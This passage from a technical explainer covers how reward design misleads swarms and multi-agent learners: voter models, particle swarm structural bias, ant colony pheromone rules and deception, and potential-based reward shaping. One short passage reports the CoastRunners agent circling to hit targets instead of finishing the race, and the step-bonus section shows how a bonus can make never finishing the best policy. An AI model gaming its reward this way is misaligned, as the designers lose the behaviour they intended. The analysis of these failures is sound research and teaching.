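Multiplying every reward by the same number changes how fast imitation of success runs but doesn't affect the weighted voters. Adding the same number to every reward affects the weighted voters but not imitation of success. Soma and colleagues compared groups of options whose average rewards were low, middle or high. The weighted voters had a clear lead at low and middle rewards but almost none at high rewards, where r̄ is close to 1 and dividing by it changes little.

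In a finite swarm, the delay also reduces accuracy. For 20 robots with exact measurements, the weighted voter model picks the better of the two original sites more than 99% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which site is better, but it lowers that figure to about 64%, by the same approximation for drift. Random changes make so small a swarm unanimous in around 28 rounds, long before a 2.8% advantage per round has much effect. A swarm of 100 would still choose correctly about 94% of the time.

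If the designer knows the constant, subtracting it before the robots use the reward restores the original speed. Alternatively, each robot can compare its own reward with another's and switch only if the other's is higher. Adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them then makes no difference, because their order stays the same. In simulations by Soma and colleagues, this rule also reached the best option faster than the weighted voters did. However, it requires robots to communicate numbers, and when all options give the same reward, the robots are comparing measurement errors.

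### A constant payment for each event

So far, every option has paid its constant once per round. If a unit instead receives a constant c each time it completes some event, such as a delivery, its reward depends on how many events it completes. With f events per round at one option and an average of f̄ across the swarm, the weighted voter equation becomes

x · (c·f − c·f̄)/(c·f̄) = x · (f − f̄)/f̄.

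When every option gives the same reward c per event, c cancels out, so the group moves towards the option with the most events per round. Under imitation of success, the size of c still affects the speed of this movement but not its direction. A fixed drop of pheromone per trip and a fixed bonus per step in reinforcement learning are rewards of this kind.

Robots in the earlier foraging example could make 12 visits to the poor source in the time it took to make 6 to the good one. If they advertise in proportion to their visits, the odds in favour of the poor source double each round, and its share passes 99% in 7 rounds. If they advertised in proportion to the total quality collected (60 against 48), the good source would pass 99% instead, but it would take 21 rounds. The swarm converges three times as fast on the faulty signal because the two sources differ more in visits than in total quality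 collected. Quick convergence is therefore not evidence that a swarm has found a good option.

The event rate is a good proxy when it ranks options as G does. If all items are worth the same, the source with more deliveries is also the source with more value, and a constant reward per delivery is exactly right. Suppose instead that one source has items Q times as valuable and the other allows F times as many visits. Counting visits picks the wrong source only if F is greater than 1 but less than Q. In the example, F is 2 and Q is 2.5, so counting visits picks the wrong source.

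Whether faster events bring more influence also depends on the copying rule. If robots in the model of Valentini and colleagues advertise for the same average time after every visit, whatever they found, those with a short trip return to advertise more often, but they also reconsider their choice more often. On average, each site gains as many supporters as it loses, so trip length favours neither site and the outcome again depends on drift. Valentini and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Montes de Oca and others, in which robots follow the majority opinion among their neighbours. Travel time is the only signal of quality in that earlier model, and the site with the shorter trip tends to win because its supporters return to the nest sooner. The swarm is certain to choose the better site only if enough robots favour it at the start.

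### Particle swarms on a flat objective

Particle swarms compare scores and ignore their size, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If all scores are equal, though, the comparisons give no guidance, and the particles keep moving anyway. Let p be a particle's position, v its velocity, b the best position it has visited and g the best that any particle has found. At each step, the particle updates its velocity and then its position:

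new v = w·v + c·u₁·(b − p) + c·u₂·(g − p)

new p = p + new v.

Here w determines how much of the old velocity remains, c sets the strength of the two pulls, and u₁ and u₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1.

On a flat objective, no later position improves on the first. If particles update their memory only when they find a better score, b stays at the particle's starting point and g at the starting point of an arbitrary member of the swarm. Andriciuc, Popescu and Turturean (2026), in *Non-Gaussianity of the Stagnation Law in Particle Swarm Optimization*, analyse this situation in one dimension. They show that, for stable settings, a particle ends up scattering around the midpoint between b and g, with a standard deviation of

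½ · |g − b| · √( c(1 + w) / (12(1 − w²) − c(7 − 5w)) ).

With w = 0.7 and c = 1.4, this spread is 0.70 times the distance between a particle's own best position and the group's best. If the two are the same point, the distance is zero and the particle settles there. The swarm therefore keeps searching around positions that are no better than any others.

Over many runs, these midpoints tend to fall near the centre of the search space. If b and g are independent random points between 0 and 1, their midpoint lies in the middle half of the range 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single random point. A swarm tested on a problem whose solution is near the centre would therefore look better than it is.

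Researchers call this kind of preference structural bias and measure it with a random objective. In *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014), Kononova, Corne and colleagues assign every point an independent random score between 0 and 1. An algorithm can still rank the points it visits, so it runs as usual, but good scores are equally likely everywhere. Over many runs, an unbiased algorithm's best points should be spread evenly, and any pattern must come from the algorithm itself.

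Kononova and colleagues ran a standard particle swarm 50 times at each of three sizes, in 30 dimensions and with 300,000 evaluations per run. With 5 particles, the best points gathered near the corners of the search space and away from the middle. With 20, they were spread fairly evenly. With 100, they tended to lie towards one corner and away from the opposite one. The particles kept all of their old velocity (w = 1). The formula above gives no finite scatter for that value, so a speed limit was needed to restrain them. These settings may be why the pattern looks so different from a pull towards the centre, but the researchers could not attribute it to any single part of the algorithm.

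A genetic algorithm, which blends pairs of candidate solutions and keeps the better results, did show a bias towards the centre. The bias was barely visible with 5 candidates and very clear with 100, probably partly because the average of a larger random starting population tends to lie closer to the centre. The average of five random points between 0 and 1 typically lies about 0.13 from the centre, compared with about 0.03 for 100 points. If blending draws a population together around its own average, a large population will end up near the centre almost every time. Enlarging the population to explore more widely can therefore strengthen the bias.

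Structural bias can also affect the search when the objective carries information. On a standard test function whose best solution is at the edge of the search space, larger populations failed to find good solutions near that edge. The bias mattered less on functions with a single clear optimum, because the scores guided the search strongly enough to overcome it. Kononova and colleagues compare the bias to a tilted pinball machine, where the player has some control but the balls keep rolling to the lower side.

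Testing for this is now routine and can be automated. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) describes a toolbox called BIAS, which applies 39 statistical tests to an algorithm's results on the random objective, and a successor that uses deep learning to classify the bias. Pulls towards the centre and towards the boundaries are the two most common patterns, and many leading optimisers show some form of bias. Such a test gives designers an easy way to find out where a group will go when its signal is weak, but it doesn't measure how well the algorithm finds high scores.

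### A swarm that reads no payoff

Equal rewards can also be a sign of a good outcome. Soma and colleagues simulated 2,000 foragers choosing between two sites of quality 0.7, where crowding reduced the reward four times as steeply at one site as at the other. About 80% of the foragers settled at the site less affected by crowding. Both sites then gave a reward of 0.62, and no forager could gain by moving, so the state was a Nash equilibrium. Ecologists call it the ideal free distribution. When food patches differ in richness and foragers share what they find, the number of foragers on each patch under this distribution is proportional to the patch's richness.

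*A learner-free swarm approximates the explore–exploit equilibrium allocation* (Wilkerson, 2026) describes simulated foragers that come close to this distribution without using any reward. They never measure how rich a patch is or how much they have eaten. They explore in random hops, most of them short and a few very long. A forager that lands on food becomes active. Each of its neighbours also becomes active if at least 18% of the foragers within that neighbour's own range are active, and then takes short steps towards the food. A forager with five neighbours needs one of them to be active, while a forager with six needs two. As a patch fills up, the required number rises, recruitment stops and foragers leave to explore again.

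Across 64 simulations with 200 foragers, the number of foragers on a patch rose with its richness at a slope of 1.14 on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the number was proportional to richness, while at 1.14 a patch twice as rich attracts about 2.2 times as many foragers. When Wilkerson made recruited foragers take their short steps in random directions, the slope fell to 0.006, so richness had practically no influence. Removing the limit on crowding lowered the slope only to 0.95, but the foragers matched the resources less closely.

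This swarm gets information about value from the rate of discoveries. A richer patch has more places to find food, so foragers land on it more often, and each landing starts the same recruitment process whatever the patch is worth. Like a swarm with a constant reward per visit, this one responds to the number of events, but here the event rate reflects the patch's value. A patch with a few very valuable items would presumably attract too few foragers, since the rule doesn't take into account what an item is worth. Wilkerson also tested whether the replicator equation describes how foragers move between patches, and it fitted poorly, so the rule is not just ordinary payoff-following.

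Wilkerson compared the swarm with four types of trained reinforcement learner, which had the same sensing range and 150,000 steps of training. Where food was clustered, the swarm and the best learner both collected 80% of the physical maximum. Where food was scarce, the best learner collected 33% and the swarm 22%, compared with 14% for random behaviour. The swarm tracked the richness of patches more closely (slopes of 0.99 and 1.02, against 0.69 to 0.97 for the learners), but food intake was more unequal among its foragers. Its proportions were right on average but varied a lot from patch to patch.

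The gap between the learners and the swarm was largest when Wilkerson changed the objective. In a simpler game without spatial search, each patch gave a fixed reward however many foragers used it, so the best outcome was for every forager to use the richest patch. The learners reached 80–97% of the optimum, while the swarm kept spreading out and reached 45%. A fixed rule can replace a reward when the designer knows in advance that the task requires spreading out and that richer patches are easier to find, but the rule cannot detect a change in either condition.

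## Pheromone trails that reinforce the wrong choice

When robots copy one another directly, a choice has influence only while some robot still holds it. A pheromone trail remains after the ant that laid it has moved on, so it acts as a shared memory for the colony. Its strength reflects how often ants took the path and how much each deposited, so whether a strong trail marks a good path depends largely on the deposit rule.

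### Three ways to mark a tour

Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, applied artificial ants to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In each round, every ant builds a complete tour. It moves from city to city, choosing among those it has not yet visited with a probability proportional to

(trail on the step)^α · (1/length of the step)^β.

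A larger α makes ants follow trails more closely, and a larger β makes them prefer nearby cities. Between rounds, part of every trail evaporates and the ants' new deposits strengthen the steps they used.

*Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies* (Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo, 1991), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed three rules for depositing pheromone. Under the first two, an ant deposits pheromone as it moves. The first rule adds a constant Q to each step, and the second adds Q divided by the length of that step. Under the third, the ant completes its tour and then adds Q divided by the tour's total length to each step.

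Four cities at the corners of a narrow rhombus with diagonals of 1 and 6 illustrate how the rules differ. The tour around the outside is 12.17 long, and a tour that uses both diagonals and two opposite sides is 13.08 long. The table shows how much trail one ant lays on each tour and the average results from the 1996 experiments on a 30-city problem.

| Deposit on each step | Trail on the shorter tour | Trail on the longer tour | Average result, 30 cities |
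|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4.00Q | 4.00Q | 426.740 |
| Q / length of the step | 1.32Q | 1.82Q | 427.315 |
| Q / length of the tour | 0.33Q | 0.31Q | 424.250 |

A constant amount per step gives both tours the same total trail, because both have four steps. Dividing that amount by the length of the step gives the longer tour 39% more trail here, because one of its steps is very short. Only the third rule uses the true objective, G, the length of the whole tour. It did best in the experiments and was the only one to find the best tour known at the time, with a length of 423.741.

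The averages differ by less than 1%, partly because Dorigo and colleagues tuned each rule separately and the best settings all included a strong preference for nearby cities (β = 5). In the 1991 tests on ten cities, trails had almost no effect under the two rules that mark each step as the ant moves, and neither rule ever found the best tour without the preference for nearby cities. The third rule didn't converge without that preference, so its better deposit was not enough on its own.

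Trip time also favours short paths in real ants, as it does in the foraging robots. The review article *Ant colony optimization* (Blum, 2005) points out that artificial ants lack this advantage because they usually all finish in the same round. A designer who copies the constant deposit but not the timing therefore leaves out what made the pheromone reflect path quality.

### What happens when every choice adds one unit

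Suppose two branches lead to the same food and each starts with one unit of trail. Each ant picks a branch with probability proportional to the amount of trail on it, then adds one unit to that branch, and the trail never evaporates. The first ant is equally likely to pick either branch. If it picks A, the trails are 2 and 1, and the next ant picks A with probability 2/3. After two ants, the number that have picked A is 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3.

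The same pattern holds for any number of ants. A particular sequence of n choices, k of them for A, has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that exactly k ants choose A is 1/(n + 1) for every k. A's long-run share is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2021), in *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths*, show more generally that every way of dividing the ants among several such branches is equally likely.

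Half of all colonies therefore end up with more than 75% of their ants on one branch, though neither branch is better. The branch the first ant picks has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. Unlike the copying robots, whose shares drift until all of them agree, this colony settles at an arbitrary split, because each new unit is a smaller fraction of the total trail. Starting with ten units on each branch makes lopsided results less common: the standard deviation of A's final share falls from 29 to 11 percentage points. Evaporation makes them more common because it stops the total from growing, so new deposits keep the same weight and the shares drift until one branch has practically all the trail.

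If deposits are proportional to quality, the better branch takes over. When A receives 2 units of pheromone per choice and B receives 1, B's trail grows roughly as the square root of A's. Ignoring chance, B's share falls to 1% after about 5,000 ants. With qualities of 1.25 and 1, this would take nearly 8 billion ants, because old deposits keep diluting the new ones. Evaporation removes this delay. In a large colony with the same 1.25 and 1 qualities that loses 10% of its trail each round, A's share follows the replicator equation, slowed by a factor of ten, and passes 99% in about 220 rounds. Blum simulated a similar case with evaporation and branches of lengths 1 and 2, where ants deposited 1/length per trip. The colonies converged on the short branch, and those with 100 ants fluctuated much less than those with 10.

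### Constant deposits on a network

A constant deposit can still lead a colony to the shortest path if the ants are less likely to reach the food by a longer one. In *Finding geodesics on graphs using reinforcement learning* (Kious, Mailler and Schapira, 2020), each ant wanders through a network from the nest until it reaches the food. It chooses each step with probability proportional to the trail on it and often turns back, and a longer path gives it more chances to do so. If a path has ℓ steps, each with trail w, the chance that the ant arrives by that path is proportional to w/ℓ. With equal trails on paths of one and two steps, two thirds of the ants arrive by the shorter one.

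The ants then lay one unit of pheromone on each step of their way home, leaving out any loops. Kious and colleagues prove that almost all ants end up on a shortest path in any network built by joining paths end to end or side by side. The result depends on ants responding in exact proportion to the trail. If they respond more strongly, the colony can settle permanently on the longer route in at least one simple network. If they respond more weakly, they keep using every route.

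When the ants lay the trail also matters. In the 2021 paper, they mark every step they cross on the way out, including steps on paths they later abandon. Solving the paper's equations for two separate paths, one of two steps and one of three, gives a permanent split in which 81% of the ants arrive by the shorter path and 19% by the longer. About 57% of all ants set out along the longer path at least once and mark it, whichever way they finally arrive, so the trail measures exploration as well as success.

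A trail laid by one group can also draw another group off its shortest path, because the marks don't show which nest an ant came from. Mailler and Varin (2026), in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs*, studied ants from two nests with one food source, under the rule that ants lay trail on the way home. If both nests and the food are all one step apart and each nest sends out half the ants, a quarter of all ants permanently take a two-step route through the other nest.

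### When the problem or the algorithm misleads the ants

In most applications, ants assemble a solution from parts, and each part has its own pheromone trail. In the conference tutorial *Ant Colony Optimization*, Blum (2005) sets out two assumptions behind this design, each of which can fail. The first is that good solutions consist of good parts, where a part is good if the solutions containing it have high quality on average. The second is that good parts receive more pheromone than bad ones.

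Researchers use the term first-order deception when the problem itself leads ants away from the best solution. Suppose a route has three junctions where ants turn left or right. Turning right every time is worth 10, and any other route is worth 3 for each left turn. While ants still turn at random, routes with a left turn at a given junction are worth 6 on average, and those with a right turn there are worth 5.5. Left turns therefore receive more pheromone, and their advantage grows as more ants turn left. A large colony ends up turning left at every junction, which raises the average value of its routes from 5.75 to 9 but misses the route worth 10.

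In second-order deception, the algorithm's own features, such as how it builds solutions or what it attaches trails to, make the average solution worse over time. *Search bias in ant colony optimization* (Blum and Dorigo, 2005) covers this effect. Blum's tutorial illustrates it with four links in a row, weighted 1, 2, 2 and 1. The task is to choose two neighbouring links with the lowest total weight. Either outer pair weighs 3, and the middle pair weighs 4. An ant picks one link with probability proportional to its trail, then picks a neighbour of that link. If it starts with an outer link, it has to add the middle link next to it.

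Each middle link belongs to two of the three possible pairs, while each outer link belongs to only one. With equal trails, ants build each outer pair 37.5% of the time and the middle pair 25% of the time. If each ant deposits 1 divided by the weight of its pair on both links in that pair, it adds an average of 0.125 to each outer link and 0.1875 to each middle link. The middle links gain more trail even though the pairs that contain them are heavier on average. Later ants therefore choose the middle pair more often.

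In a very large colony, the middle pair's share settles at about 54%, and the average weight rises from 3.25 to 3.54. The ants would do better choosing at random. If every pair received the same deposit, every ant would end up choosing the middle pair, and the average weight would be 4. A deposit based on quality reduces the bias toward the middle pair but can't remove it, because the middle links also receive pheromone whenever ants build a good pair.

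Blum and Dorigo introduced a condition for spotting this risk. An algorithm and a problem form a competition-balanced system if, at every stage, each part an ant could add next belongs to the same number of complete solutions, counting different orders of building the same solution separately. The example has six ways to build a pair. An outer link appears in two of them and a middle link in four, so the system is unbalanced.

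The travelling salesman problem passes this test, because every unvisited city leaves the same number of ways to finish the tour. Researchers first developed ant algorithms on this problem, so they were unlikely to see the fault there. It did appear in job-shop scheduling, the task of ordering jobs on machines, where Blum reports that some ant algorithms produced worse schedules on average the longer they ran. Failing the test shows only that harmful bias is possible, and the tutorial leaves open whether passing it rules such bias out.

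Blum and Dorigo's main remedy is to attach the trails to different features of a solution. In the example, a separate trail for each pair would remove the middle links' advantage. Larger problems have far too many complete solutions to give each its own trail, so the designer has to find parts that compete more fairly.

Another option is to let only the best ant of each round deposit pheromone. With ten ants and equal trails, the chance that all ten build the middle pair is about one in a million, so that pair would almost never be reinforced as a pair. However, this increases optimisation pressure, which can make the colony converge before it has searched enough.

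A third approach, based on gradient ascent, addresses the cause more directly. If an ant had a probability p of choosing a part, the update strengthens that part in proportion to 1 − p and weakens the alternatives. When an ant has no alternative, p is 1 and the update does not strengthen the part, so a middle link would get no credit for being the only link an ant could add. Blum notes that this kind of update avoids some types of bias, although few people had used it in practice by 2005. *Understanding Ant Colony Optimization Search through Local Optima Networks* (Rojas-Morales, Montero and colleagues, 2026) still lists biases from how solutions are represented and how the trails are structured among the reasons ant algorithms are hard to analyse.

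### A trail that outlasts the food

A trail that marks the best option can still mislead a group after conditions change. Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, studied this in a model of the nematode *C. elegans*, which they hope biologists can engineer to forage as a swarm. A worm chooses food patch i with a probability proportional to τᵢ·Aᵢ, where τᵢ is the strength of the trail at the patch and Aᵢ is the attractiveness of the food. The worm then adds a fixed amount Q to that patch's trail, regardless of the patch's value. Each trail keeps a fraction ρ of its strength from one step to the next.

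From this they derive how one worm's choice changes the probabilities for the next. If a worm chooses patch i, the probability of that patch rises by a fraction

Q·Aᵢ / (ρ·S + Q·Aᵢ)

of the distance to 1, where S is the sum of τ·A over all patches. The other probabilities shrink by the same fraction. This has the form of Cross Learning, the reinforcement learning rule that follows the replicator equation on average. The deposit is constant, but the size of the step depends on A, because the worms can sense the food for themselves. If all patches were equally attractive, the choice would be left to drift. The step also shrinks as trail builds up, so what acts as the reward depends on past traffic as well as on the food.

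The model closely matched recordings of 299 real worms on plates with four patches of different densities, but this is only weak evidence about trails. Vellinger and colleagues chose Q to fit the same recordings, and they took the attractiveness curve from earlier work, which had already explained such distributions well without any pheromone.

In their main experiment, Vellinger and colleagues simulated a swarm choosing among three patches. The swarm started with about 90% of its probability on a patch worth nothing. Of the other two, one had an attractiveness of 2.73 and the other had none. These two swapped values at epoch 100, and the simulation continued to epoch 500. The swarm moved to the newly good patch in only 13 of 100 runs and stayed with an outdated choice in the rest. The researchers then made 10% of the individuals explorers, which could not detect the trail but still laid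 pheromone and sensed food. With these explorers, the swarm relocated in all 100 runs.

However, the simulation represented the pheromone trail indirectly, using a replay memory, which is a store of past choices and rewards that the learning program uses at every update. The size of the store, 350 in this experiment, played the role of evaporation. But a limited store drops old entries altogether, while a real trail fades gradually, so a memory size of 350 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of evaporation.

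The replay memory also limits what we can conclude about trails from the 13% figure. Under the formula for choosing a patch, a patch with zero attractiveness is never chosen, however strong its trail is. After the switch, only the new patch had any attractiveness, so by that formula every worm should have gone there at once. The swarm's failure to relocate must therefore come from the replay memory. The experiment shows that a learner with a long memory can stay with an outdated choice, but it doesn't show that pheromone would trap real worms in the same way.

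A pheromone trail could still hold worms at an exhausted patch if the patch kept some attraction. On the paper's attractiveness curve, even a patch with no bacteria has a value of about 0.14. A new patch with a value of 2.73 is about 20 times as attractive, so the old patch would keep most of the worms as long as its trail was more than 20 times as strong. A ratio that high is plausible after 100 epochs of reinforcement.

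### Forgetting and exploring

How long such a trap lasts depends on how quickly the trail fades. If 50% of the trail evaporates each round, a trail that nobody renews falls to 5% of its strength in about 4 rounds. At 10% evaporation this takes 28 rounds, and at 1% it takes 298. Slower evaporation also makes the trail more accurate, because it averages over more choices. The trail reflects roughly the last 100 rounds at 1% evaporation, compared with the last 10 at 10%, which makes random errors about a third as large. The designer has to weigh this accuracy against how quickly the group can respond to a change.

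Vellinger and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the memory size, the time before the switch and the proportion of explorers, with five runs for each combination. Swarms with short memories adapted quickly, and the other two settings made little difference to them. The effect of memory size levelled off at about 400. Beyond that, swarms adapted more easily if they had spent less time at the first patch or included more explorers. With a memory size of 800, a swarm could benefit even if only 1% of its members were explorers.

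When deposits are more informative, the trail also doesn't need to last as long. In experiments by Dorigo and colleagues, the whole-tour rule worked best when only half of the trail remained from one tour to the next. The two rules that mark each step as the ant moves worked best when 99% remained after each move, or about 74% over a 30-city tour. They explain that early trails, which come mainly from ants choosing nearby cities, have to fade for the whole-tour rule to make use of the better information in later tours.

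Evaporation can't help if every ant keeps renewing the same trail. With a high value of α, the ants in the 1996 experiments eventually all made the same tour, and the search stopped. Extra deposits on the best tour so far sped up the search at first, but too many kept the colony close to a poor tour. In their review *Ant Colony Optimization* (2019), Dorigo and Stützle note that the original Ant System never matched the best specialised algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, and that much later research tried to improve it. The *MAX–MIN* Ant System, one of the most successful improved versions, keeps every trail between a lower and an upper limit, so no option ever becomes practically impossible. It also commonly resets the trails when the search stagnates.

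Explorers that ignore the trail also help by bringing in new information. Suppose 90 of 100 worms keep returning to an exhausted patch with an attractiveness of 0.14, while ten explorers find a new patch with an attractiveness of 2.73. Once the trails have adjusted, the trail to the old patch is nine times as strong as the trail to the new one. A worm that follows trails then chooses the new patch with probability 2.73/(2.73 + 9 × 0.14), or about 68%. Its deposit strengthens the new trail further, so the rest of the swarm soon follows.

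This depends on whether explorers can recognise good food without the trail. If the trail is the only signal, they can only choose at random. They still keep other options open, but the group benefits from what they find only if the amount of pheromone they deposit depends on the quality of the food.

The trails a swarm forms depend on where pheromone is laid as well as how much. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026) added 30 agents to a simulated swarm of 300 ants that deposited pheromone at a constant rate. When the added agents moved like the other ants but laid more pheromone, the swarm formed dense clusters. When they laid the same increased amount but had learned where to move, the swarm usually formed long, thin trails. Their training rewarded the shape of the trails and how closely the ants kept to them.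 This reward is a proxy, because a well-formed trail is useful only if it leads somewhere worth going.

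## Bonus rewards in cooperative reinforcement learning

Pitteri and colleagues trained their agents only on a proxy, the shape of the trails. In cooperative reinforcement learning, designers more often keep the true reward and add a bonus F to it. The bonus helps when the true reward is too sparse to learn from, but it can also change which behaviour receives the most total reward.

### A constant bonus for every step

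A team of robots might earn 10 points for finishing a task, plus a bonus of c points for each step before that. Reinforcement learners usually count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value. If the team could finish now but waits one more step, it gains c points and loses 1% of 10 points, or 0.1. The same comparison applies at every later step, so if c is above 0.1, the best policy is never to finish.

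The total for a team that takes k steps and then finishes is

c·(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) + 10·γ^k = 100c + (10 − 100c)·γ^k.

With a bonus of 0.05 per step, finishing after 20 steps is worth 9.1 points and never finishing is worth 5. If the bonus is 0.2, finishing after 20 steps is worth 11.8 points and never finishing is worth 20, so the team does better by not finishing. A constant penalty can have the opposite effect and favour ending the task too early, if the team can also end it by failing. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a team that needs 69 or more steps to finish does better by breaking down at once and scoring zero.

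The same constant is harmless when a task never ends, because the team receives c on every step whatever it does. Every policy gains 100c, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. As with the constant reward per visit in a foraging swarm, the bonus is harmful only if the robots' behaviour determines how often they collect it.

A game's own points can have the same effect as a step bonus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a 2016 experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the race.

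### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a bonus that leaves the best behaviour of a single learner unchanged. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the depot. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, meaning one run of the task from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

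[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain. The starting potential is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero, and so does the final term as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer normally sets Φ to zero at every final state. In both cases, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever route the robots take.

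This stops robots from gaining by going in circles. If robots earned 1 point for each step towards the depot and lost nothing for stepping away, a robot could earn a point every two steps by stepping back and forth forever. When the potential is minus the distance, stepping away loses points. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loop can still show a small positive bonus, but no policy gains from it overall. For example, a robot 10 steps from the depot that steps away and back collects 0.199 points, but the 10 points of bonus for the rest of its route now arrive two steps later, which makes them worth 0.199 less.

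The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a task can end in a delivery worth 10 points or a breakdown worth nothing, and the designer sets the potential to zero after a delivery but leaves it at 15 after a breakdown. The final term then makes a breakdown worth 15 points, so the robots score more by breaking down than by delivering.

The constant step bonus fails for the same reason. A potential of −100c in every state gives a bonus of exactly c per step, but the potential has to rise to zero when the task ends, so finishing should earn an extra 100c. If the designer adds this reward, the total for finishing after k steps becomes 100c + 10·γ^k, and the team again does best by finishing as soon as possible.

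### The theorem for groups

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the result to several learners, each with its own reward and, optionally, its own potential. They prove that the game has the same Nash equilibria with or without the bonuses. If the other robots' policies stay fixed, the bonuses change a robot's total reward by the same amount whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same. An equilibrium is a set of mutual best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that the equilibria are unchanged, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, published the same year while the paper by Lu and colleagues was under review.

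Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus without the potential-based form changes the equilibria of some game. Their construction uses only three states. A robot can go straight to its destination or pass through a checkpoint, and the bonuses on the two routes differ in a way no potential can produce. If the detour earns 2 more points in bonuses, the true reward can be set to 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The robot should then go straight, but with the bonuses the detour scores 1 point higher.

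The converse describes a worst case. A bonus that breaks the rule fails in some game but may do no harm in the designer's game, so breaking the rule removes a guarantee without making failure certain.

The theorem also implies that potential-based bonuses preserve bad equilibria. In the earlier example with two food sources, two robots that each earned a point per visit crowded onto the near source, which gave a true score of 56 when 108 was possible. Potential-based bonuses would leave that outcome stable. To remove it, the designer would need different individual rewards, such as difference rewards, which measure what each robot adds to the group's result.

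### Which equilibrium, and how soon

Many cooperative tasks have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Suppose two robots have to meet at a site to lift an object. Meeting at site A is worth 10, meeting at site B is worth 4, and missing each other is worth nothing. Both meeting points are equilibria. A robot does better at B if its partner goes there more than 71% of the time (10/14). A potential can be higher near either site and still satisfy the theorem. If it is higher near B, it can lead the robots to choose B more often than that during early exploration, and the pair may then settle there, whereas a potential that is higher near A makes the better outcome more likely.

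*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested bonuses in simulated football for keeping a distance from teammates and for taking on roles. It likewise says that such bonuses in theory change only exploration. Devlin and Kudenko make this precise for learners that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting the table at the potentials instead of at zero. Bahrpeyma adds that a learner given the bonus and one started at the potentials behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as most simple rules do.

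The potential therefore works like a first guess at how good each state is. Lu and colleagues show that if the guess is exactly right, an agent can identify the best action from the next reward and the bonus alone. However, a designer would need to have solved the task already to know the exact value of every state.

A bonus of the right form can speed up learning without improving the final result. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) reports an example from Level-Based Foraging, a game in which two agents have to pick up each food item together. A bonus based on the discounted change in distance to the nearest food nearly doubled the average return over training, but the final return was 0.66 with the bonus and 0.70 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The bonus rewarded an agent for approaching its own nearest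 food even when this took the pair further from an item they could both reach.

Adding a constant to the potential makes no difference in the theory, but Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that it measurably changes how well neural networks learn.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to fade a bonus out, or to improve the potential as the group learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, addressed a gap in the earlier proofs, which assumed a fixed potential. The guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

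F = γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s).

Bahrpeyma warns that multiplying the whole bonus by a falling weight doesn't meet this condition. Ignoring discounting, a robot that enters an area with a potential of 10 while the weight is 1, and leaves after the weight has dropped to 0.5, earns 10 points on the way in and loses only 5 on the way out. If the designer applies the weight to each potential separately, the robot loses 5 points when the weight drops, even if it stands still, and another 5 when it leaves. If the weight changes only between episodes, the bonuses within each episode still cancel out.

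A second difficulty is that the potential may have changed by the time a learner trains on a step from its replay memory. A step from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 5 earns a bonus of 1. If every potential later rises by 3, recalculating both potentials still gives 1 (8 − 7), but updating only the arrival state gives 4 (8 − 4). With that error, a robot moving in circles would appear to earn a positive bonus on every step.

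Both consistent methods have a drawback. If the original bonuses are kept, a training batch can mix bonuses computed from different versions of the potential. If they are recalculated, the learner's target changes after each update. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which method works better in practice.

The potential can also come from a model trained on human data. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored pictures of simulated football matches by how closely they matched a written description of good teamwork. They used this score as the potential, set it to zero on the final step, and let a second model switch between several descriptions during training. The method achieved a higher win rate and play closer to human tactics. A team rewarded directly with the picture score could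 collect reward all match by holding a high-scoring formation. When the score is used as a potential, holding that formation earns a slightly negative bonus because of discounting.

### Rewards that keep only the order

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace the reward instead of adding to it. Their program compares pairs of trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour) and trains a network to give more reward to whichever had the higher true reward. They prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the new reward ranks every trajectory available to each agent as the old one did, for any fixed policies of the other agents.

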